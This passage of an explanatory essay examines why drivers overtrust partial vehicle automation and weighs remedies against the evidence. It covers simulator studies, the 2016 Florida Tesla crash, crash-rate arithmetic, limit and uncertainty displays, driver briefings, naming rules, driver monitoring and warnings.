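Automation can delay drivers' reactions for reasons other than trust. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres with or without automation and rated their awareness of the situation. Those with automation rated themselves more aware but travelled further before responding to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as an indicating vehicle, and surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

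George Nasser, the study's lead author, told Downes that drivers pay less attention to the automation as their trust in it grows. He may be right, but comparing automated with manual driving can't separate the effect of trust from that of everything else that changes when a person stops steering. The more direct finding is that drivers overrated their own alertness, which is another way to underestimate the risk.

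*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, also found that with automation, drivers responded later and came closer to a collision. But it found only an isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, which it describes as a possible false positive. Most of the delay therefore seems to have occurred between seeing the hazard and acting on it. A driver who expected the car to act would hesitate at that point, but a driver who distrusted the car might also respond late because she had to move her hands back to the wheel.

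Distraction can have the same effect. In another experiment by Payre, with 113 drivers, those who did a distracting task while the car drove took longer to respond when the automation failed. Fatigue is a third possibility. In the first Volvo experiment, three of the 30 drivers reported extreme sleepiness after only half an hour of supervising the car.

Distraction and sleepiness can result from overtrust, since a driver who believes her car cannot fail has little reason to stay alert. But a dull journey can make a wary driver sleepy too. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to measure it before the failure and compare drivers who have done the same task for the same length of time. Even then, some drivers may respond late just because they have slower reactions.

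Drivers may also respond better if they have seen the car make mistakes. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested this with automatic emergency braking. Its 48 participants drove through a simulated suburb with a system that missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. When the system was less sensitive, drivers were more vigilant and handled a potentially fatal failure better. They performed worse when the car had more automation, regardless of the system's sensitivity.

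Drivers who had seen the brakes miss a hazard had probably stopped expecting them to work every time, but this doesn't mean carmakers should make brakes less sensitive. If a system misses three times as many hazards, crashes will fall only if the share of those hazards that drivers fail to handle drops to less than a third of what it was. An experiment with one staged failure can't show whether drivers become that much more vigilant.

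### Trust on public roads

Experience on real roads does not always make people trust a car more. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) studied 106 employees of the Dutch road authority who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes and also rode as a passenger, in two cars made by Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. An expert in the front passenger seat explained the systems.

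Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the car to handle 12 situations without them taking over. The table shows the average ratings for five of these situations.

| Situation | Before driving | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance and staying in lane | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Motorway bend | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
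| Lane comes to an end | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Trust rose in the first two situations, which all the cars could handle. It fell in five others, including motorway bends, where the cars sometimes strayed out of their lane. Most participants had experienced this problem themselves.

None of Walker and colleagues' participants met a deer, but they still became more doubtful that the car would brake for one. Itoh's drivers, by contrast, extended their confidence in gentle braking to situations the car couldn't handle. The expert's explanations to Walker's participants may account for the difference. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of driving from the effects of the expert's advice or the presentation participants attended beforehand.

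Some overtrust probably remained two weeks later. None of the cars could brake for a deer or merge by itself when the lane ended, so the correct rating in both cases was 1, but the averages were still above 2. However, an unsure person might choose 2 or 3 without relying on the car, and the study did not test how anyone responded to a hazard.

Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, found a large rise in trust among 30 first-time users of Mercedes' Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on a German motorway. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale. The system was active for about 16 minutes per person and worked only up to 60 km/h, so on average it drove each person about 16 km at most.

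Such a short distance provides almost no evidence about rare failures. But the participants' trust may have been justified, because the system operated only in slow traffic, behind another vehicle and in good conditions. Nine of them felt they had to keep monitoring it, although Level 3 systems don't require it. The study included no emergencies, so Schwindt-Drews and colleagues could not see whether the most trusting participants would have been slow to take over.

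Regular users have had more time to become overconfident. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. The share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

All three systems require constant supervision, so these answers are worrying, but they may not reveal overtrust. A driver may be comfortable because she thinks the car can't fail, because she misunderstands what she is required to do, or because she accepts the risk. The differences between the systems are also hard to interpret, since people keen on automation may be more likely to buy some cars than others.

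*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes interviews with users of Tesla's systems whose cars had switched the automation off because the driver seemed inattentive. It classes such cases as complacency. One user admitted to "just not paying attention" when the car was new. Another had forgotten to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. That driver may have trusted the car too much, but could equally have been absorbed in the call.

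### A fatal crash in Florida

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Nasser, who mentioned the crash to Downes as a worst case, said the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which Autopilot was active.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2017. Tesla had not designed the car's systems to detect a lorry crossing its path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. The Board concluded that both drivers could have seen each other in time to prevent the crash. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. It also criticized Autopilot's design for allowing him to disengage from driving for so long.

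Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive at that moment. They inferred overreliance from how he had used Autopilot. He had kept his hands off the wheel for most of the journey despite repeated warnings, and he was using the system on a road with junctions, although Tesla's manual recommended it for motorways without junctions.

This is strong evidence of overreliance in the everyday sense, because the driver left the car to do a job he was supposed to supervise. It is weaker evidence of what he believed. He may have thought Autopilot would stop for a crossing lorry, never considered the possibility, or known that it might not stop and accepted the risk. Nasser attributes the driver's failure to intervene to an incomplete understanding of the system, but investigators could no longer ask the driver what he understood.

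The driver in Florida may also have held the wheel for longer than the recorded 25 seconds, because the car sensed his hands through the force they applied to the wheel and could miss a light grip. One user in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Either way, the driver in Florida did not brake or steer away from a lorry that he had time to see.

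### From crash reports to crash rates

In April 2024, the American regulator NHTSA closed an investigation after reviewing 956 crashes involving Teslas suspected of using Autopilot. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA judged that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, which left a dangerous gap between what they expected of the system and what it could do.

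This supports the idea that overtrust contributes to real crashes, but NHTSA had to infer most drivers' expectations from their actions. A driver who doesn't brake for a visible obstacle may expect the car to brake, or may be looking at her phone. In January 2025, the agency stepped up an investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles. Several similar collisions can be evidence that a system's ability to detect obstacles is limited, but they are weaker evidence of whether drivers knew about that limit.

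A crash count does not give a crash rate either. In an invented example, one system is involved in 40 crashes over two billion kilometres and another in ten crashes over 100 million kilometres. The first has four times as many crashes but one-fifth as many per kilometre. Even the rates would be misleading if drivers used the first system mostly on motorways and the second in towns.

Experiments leave out a different part of the calculation. For failures that would cause a crash unless the driver intervened, the crash rate is

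crashes per km = failures per km × share of failures in which the driver does not act in time

Researchers who stage a failure decide how often the car fails, so they can estimate only how often drivers fail to act. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million km of motorway driving. Suppose that drivers failed to act in 28% of cases, as on the test track, and that every such case led to a crash of that severity. A supervised car would then match the Swedish rate if the driver had to intervene about once every 35 million km. If drivers failed to act in only 1% of cases, the car would match it with one necessary intervention every 1.26 million km.

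These assumptions are pessimistic, since many collisions hurt nobody and the test track may have made drivers unusually passive. The calculation also treats the two terms as independent, but drivers may miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. Making the car ten times more reliable might then reduce crashes by much less than a factor of ten.

Trust also affects how far people drive with the automation on. If one driver uses it for 10,000 km a year and a warier one for 1,000 km, the first will meet about ten times as many failures on similar roads. She could have more crashes with the automation on even if she watched the road just as carefully. To measure how many crashes overtrust adds, researchers would need to know how far drivers had travelled with the automation on and what they had expected of it before anything went wrong.

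## What helps drivers judge the risk correctly?

A remedy for overtrust works if it brings the driver's estimate of the risk closer to the truth. Lowering her trust in general isn't enough, because she may already judge the car correctly, or too harshly, in most situations. The driver in the earlier invented example overtrusted her car only when a stopped vehicle was ahead. If a general warning made her multiply all her risk estimates by ten, she would overestimate the risk in every other situation. Learning how badly the car handles stopped vehicles would raise only the estimate that was too low.

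| Situation | True expected loss (euros) | Her estimate at first | After a general warning | After a lesson about stopped vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following moving traffic | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Faded lane markings in rain | 50 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| A stopped vehicle ahead | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

Both drivers now judge stopped vehicles correctly, but the first thinks that following other vehicles is 20 times as risky as it is, so she may switch off automation that would have helped her. The trust-lowering introduction in the Munich experiment may have made drivers overestimate risk in the same way. Nobody who heard it crashed, but that doesn't show that they judged the car more accurately.

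Researchers rarely ask drivers to estimate the risk, so most of the evidence is indirect. A good sign that drivers are judging the risk more accurately is that they step in sooner when the car is about to fail but use it as much as before when it works.

### Showing how close the car is to its limit

A driver using adaptive cruise control can't easily tell how much of its braking power is in use. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) presents a dashboard display designed to show this. A yellow shape sank as the gap to the vehicle ahead narrowed, and grew as the car closed in on that vehicle. The shape was a triangle, like a give-way sign, but became a trapezium when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the system's braking limit of 0.28 g, and the driver had to brake manually if the shape crossed them.

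Twenty-four people drove a simulator, half of them with the display. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than the system could. Drivers without the display reacted more slowly to the longer failures and had five collisions, while those with it reacted about equally fast to failures of every length and had no collisions. Between failures, both groups used the cruise control for a similar share of the time, about two-thirds on average. The display therefore seems to have helped drivers judge when to step in without making them use the system less.

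The difference in collisions is less certain than it looks. Seppelt and Lee put the probability of such a result arising by chance at 2.5%, but if each of the five collisions were equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time. One driver may also have had several of the collisions. The braking times are better evidence because they come from many more events.

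The display didn't help in heavy rain, when the simulated radar kept losing the vehicle ahead and the car sped up. The shape on the display faded to grey as the rain grew heavier. It also froze whenever the radar failed, but Seppelt and Lee think the fading made this hard to notice. Drivers also used the cruise control so little in the rain that they braked only 46 times in response to these failures, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

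Drivers in the study could encounter up to 44 failures in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee expect the display to be more useful on real roads, where failures are rare and people rely on the system more. It could also be less useful there, because a driver who has seen the shape stay inside the lines for six months may no longer look at it.

Itoh (2008), in *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit*, proposed a simpler display that shows the hardest braking of the last several seconds. After a sharp slowdown, the driver can check how close the system came to its maximum. This could counter the ripple effect, in which success at gentle braking makes a driver more confident that the system can handle hard braking. If a system that can brake at up to 0.25 G has just braked at 0.2 G, the meter lets the driver see that it used 80% of its braking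 capacity, not just that it succeeded again.

Neither display would correct a driver who expects the car to brake for stopped traffic. Itoh says that nobody has established how to prevent such mistakes about a system's function, and that training may be the only practical solution. The mistake seems common. In an NHTSA report on early adopters of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

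### Showing how sure the car is

A car can also display its current level of uncertainty, whatever the cause. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, reports that Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with seven bars in the instrument cluster, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers who didn't, but took over faster when they had to.

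If drivers looked away when the car's confidence was high and looked up when it was low, their attention matched the risk better than before. A researcher who treated looking away as a sign of overtrust would still conclude that the bars had made things worse. Drivers may also have used the bars only as an early alarm, which would explain the faster takeovers without any change in their beliefs.

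Kunze and colleagues tested an uncertainty display with 34 participants in a simulated Level 3 car. The participants spent 20 minutes searching for targets on a tablet while the fog outside varied between four densities. One group had an animated heart in the instrument cluster that beat 50 times a minute when visibility was about a kilometre and 140 times a minute when it was about 90 metres. The car requested a takeover once, seven seconds before a collision.

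People with the heartbeat display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. They also reported a heavier workload and got less done on the tablet. Everyone had practised for at least half an hour, including several emergencies, so even the group without the display knew more about failures than most new owners do.

The displayed heart rate rose linearly as visibility fell, so a driver would see 95 beats a minute when visibility was about 550 metres. She could tell that 95 was worse than 50, but not whether it meant one failure in 100 km or one in 100,000 km. In Lee and See's terms, the display can improve the resolution of her trust, so that her trust rises and falls with the car's capability, but still leave it too high throughout. To calibrate her trust, she would also need to know how often the car fails at each heart rate.

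The car's estimate of its own uncertainty also has to be accurate. In the experiment, the researchers set the heart rate from the density of the fog, so it was never wrong. A real system can misidentify an object and still calculate a very high probability that it is right. The heart would then beat slowly when the driver most needed to look up.

### Teaching drivers about the car

Instruction is cheaper than a new display, but few drivers get any from a dealer. Most learn from the manual or by trial and error.

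In *低速ACCのシステム限界時におけるドライバの運転行動* ("Driver Behaviour at the System Limits of Low-Speed ACC"), Marumo and Kikuchi used different instructions to give people in a simulator a low, medium or high understanding of a cruise control system's limits. Those with a low understanding were slower to brake when the system reached a limit, and some of them hit the vehicle ahead.

An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute in 2026 had a less encouraging result. Its 55 participants, all new to Level 2 automation, each heard one of three short briefings. The basic one covered only their duty to watch the road and take over after an alert. The second explained how the car's cameras detect its surroundings and how the system works. The third focused on the system's limits, such as the effect of rain and fog on the sensors. After a brief practice, everyone supervised the simulated car on a motorway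 for 15 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the system to handle, and an alert sounded.

| | Basic briefing | How the system works | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the briefing (0 to 100) | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| Trust after the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Trust after practice | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Trust after the main drive | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Median time to take over (seconds) | 2.72 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

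Learning about the system's limits did not speed up drivers' reactions. Drivers who learned how the system works reacted clearly faster than those who learned its limits, but not clearly faster than those who heard the basic briefing. They also looked longer at the car's status display, which may have helped them respond to the alert. The groups were small, and the results include 21 takeover times for the 20 drivers who learned the limits, so at least one time may belong to another group.

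The briefings did not clearly affect how trust developed either. Average trust rose slightly after each of the three, even the one about limits. It then rose another 8.5 to 13 points during a short practice in which nothing went wrong.

Drivers may have reacted slowly because the briefing concerned rain and fog, but the emergency happened in stable conditions. The researchers suggest that people may have waited for visible signs of trouble instead of watching continuously. A driver who concludes from such a briefing that her car fails only in bad weather will underestimate the risk on a clear day. Marumo and Kikuchi's instructions may have covered the limit their participants later encountered, which would help explain why the results differed.

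The alert also prompted everyone to act, whatever they knew, so reaction time is a poor test of what participants believed about the car. The researchers did not ask how often participants expected the car to fail. Instruction may therefore have improved some people's estimates of the risk without making them react faster.

### Practising with failures

A few minutes of smooth driving can raise trust, so perhaps drivers should also see the car fail where it can't hurt them. Itoh's experiment, though not designed as training, provides some evidence for this. After a crash or near miss in a hard-braking trial, drivers braked earlier in at least the next several trials of that kind.

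After the crash, the drivers also braked earlier in the next trial at 0.2 G, which the system could handle. It is therefore unclear whether the crash taught them where the system's limit was or only made them more cautious everywhere. Drivers in Seppelt and Lee's study showed a similar lasting caution. They used the cruise control less while traffic was easing than while it was getting worse, even when the failures were equally severe.

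In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training*, Miller (2022) proposes an experiment that could separate these explanations. One group would train in a simulator on routine situations only, and another would also practise with ice, fog, obstacles and automation failures, including false alarms. Both groups would predict what the car would do in situations they had met and in new ones. About a month later, after some time to forget, they would be tested on both kinds of situation. A driver who had only become more cautious would expect the car to fail even where it works well.

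Practice is better at showing drivers what a failure looks like than how often one happens. If a car fails three times during 30 km of training, a driver who takes this as typical will expect a failure every 10 km. When she then drives for months with far fewer failures, she may dismiss the whole lesson. Trainers would need to tell her that they had staged the failures, and roughly how rare such failures are in normal use.

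### Names and advertising

Many drivers form their first impression of a system from its name, which can be a poor guide to what the system does. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 American drivers, who were told the names of five Level 2 systems but not which companies made them. When the name was "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, even though one of them, Super Cruise, does allow hands-free driving.

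Names may matter less once people have used the car. In the Institute's later survey of regular users, more people were comfortable treating Super Cruise as self-driving than were comfortable treating Autopilot that way. The drivers in Beggiato's simulator who had read an idealized description understood the system better after using it. But a driver who infers from a name that her car will stop for a lorry crossing its path could drive for years without learning that it won't.

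Since 2023, California law has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or advertising a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They must also give buyers a separate notice describing what the feature can and can't do. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and Full Self-Driving deceptively.

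The 2016 report on advanced safety vehicles from Japan's transport ministry also includes points for carmakers to consider when explaining safety systems to employees and dealers, and advice on designing systems that discourage overtrust. Such guidance could prevent demonstrations like those by the Tesla sales staff in China who took their hands off the wheel.

Banning misleading names for driving systems removes one source of error, but drivers still have to learn a system's limits some other way.

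### Making drivers pay attention

Unlike the other remedies, driver monitoring can change a driver's behavior without changing her estimate of the risk. A camera tracks her eyes, or a sensor detects her hands on the wheel, and an alarm sounds if she stops supervising the car.

In the first invented example, the driver valued looking away from the road at 10 euros and expected to lose 2 euros by doing it, when the true expected loss was 200. Suppose an alarm now sounds whenever she looks away, and she finds it as unpleasant as losing 9 euros. She now expects looking away to have a net value of 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 euro, so she watches the road. She still underestimates the risk by a factor of 100, and will look away again if she can silence the alarm.

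Watching the road still helps. In a 2021 experiment on automated driving, researchers varied how much of the road drivers saw and how much they took part in controlling the car. Drivers reacted 0.55 seconds faster with the highest levels of both than with the lowest, a difference of about 20 metres at 130 km/h. Their steering also varied 37% less.

A driver who is watching the road may still expect the car to act. Many of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track study still expected this after being reminded to watch the road.

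A camera may also miss a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. In the 2026 Japanese experiment, people whose trust rose more reported more mind-wandering, although the correlation was weak (0.30). Those who moved their eyes between the road and the mirrors in a more orderly way reported less mind-wandering (−0.36). The researchers suggest that monitoring systems could look for disorderly scanning, which might help detect mind-wandering. But orderly scanning had no clear link with how quickly people took over (0.11), so there is little reason yet to expect that such monitoring would lead to faster responses.

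### When warnings and explanations mislead

A driver who no longer overtrusts the car may overtrust its warnings instead. Suzuki and Marumo, in *システム限界警報の設定手法に関する考察* ("A Study of How to Set System-Limit Warnings"), found that people using low-speed cruise control relied partly on a warning to judge when the system had reached its limit. The warning came later if the designers assumed a shorter delay before the driver braked, and when the assumed delay was below 1.2 seconds, people braked late. Drivers who wait for such a warning therefore depend on the designers having estimated their reaction time correctly.

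Itoh tested his deceleration meter against this problem in a simulator with cruise control and a collision warning. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, drivers with the meter did not react late even when the warning failed to sound. They may have used the meter to judge for themselves how close the car was to its limit.

Drivers who depend on warnings can be safer than drivers who have none. Suppose drivers without warnings fail to act in 28% of dangerous failures, as in Victor and colleagues' test-track study. Suppose also that drivers with warnings always respond to them but never notice a failure that comes without one. If the car warns them of 99% of failures, they miss only 1%, even though they trust the warnings too much. They do worse than drivers without warnings only if the car warns them of fewer than 72% of failures.

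A designer can raise that percentage by making the car warn more readily, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose that a car fails in one of every 1,000 situations and warns its driver in 100 of them, including the one in which it fails. Then 99 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. The driver may learn to ignore the warnings. Or she may go from overtrusting the car to undertrusting it, and stop using the automation because she thinks a car that needs so many warnings must be dangerous.

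Explanations can cause the opposite problem by making people feel safer than they are. In two online studies, with 280 and 238 participants, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of automated driving with graphics of the car's predictions and plans. Showing the car's planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users made people feel safer. These graphics could help a nervous passenger whose trust is too low, but they don't make the car drive any better, so a driver who already overtrusts it would underestimate the risk even more. The explanation about glare in the Ulm experiment may have reassured people in the same way.

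Researchers could test whether a display informs people or only reassures them by trying it in two cars, one of which drives much worse than the other. An informative display should widen the gap between people's trust in the better car and their trust in the worse one. If the display raises trust in both cars equally, it only reassures people.
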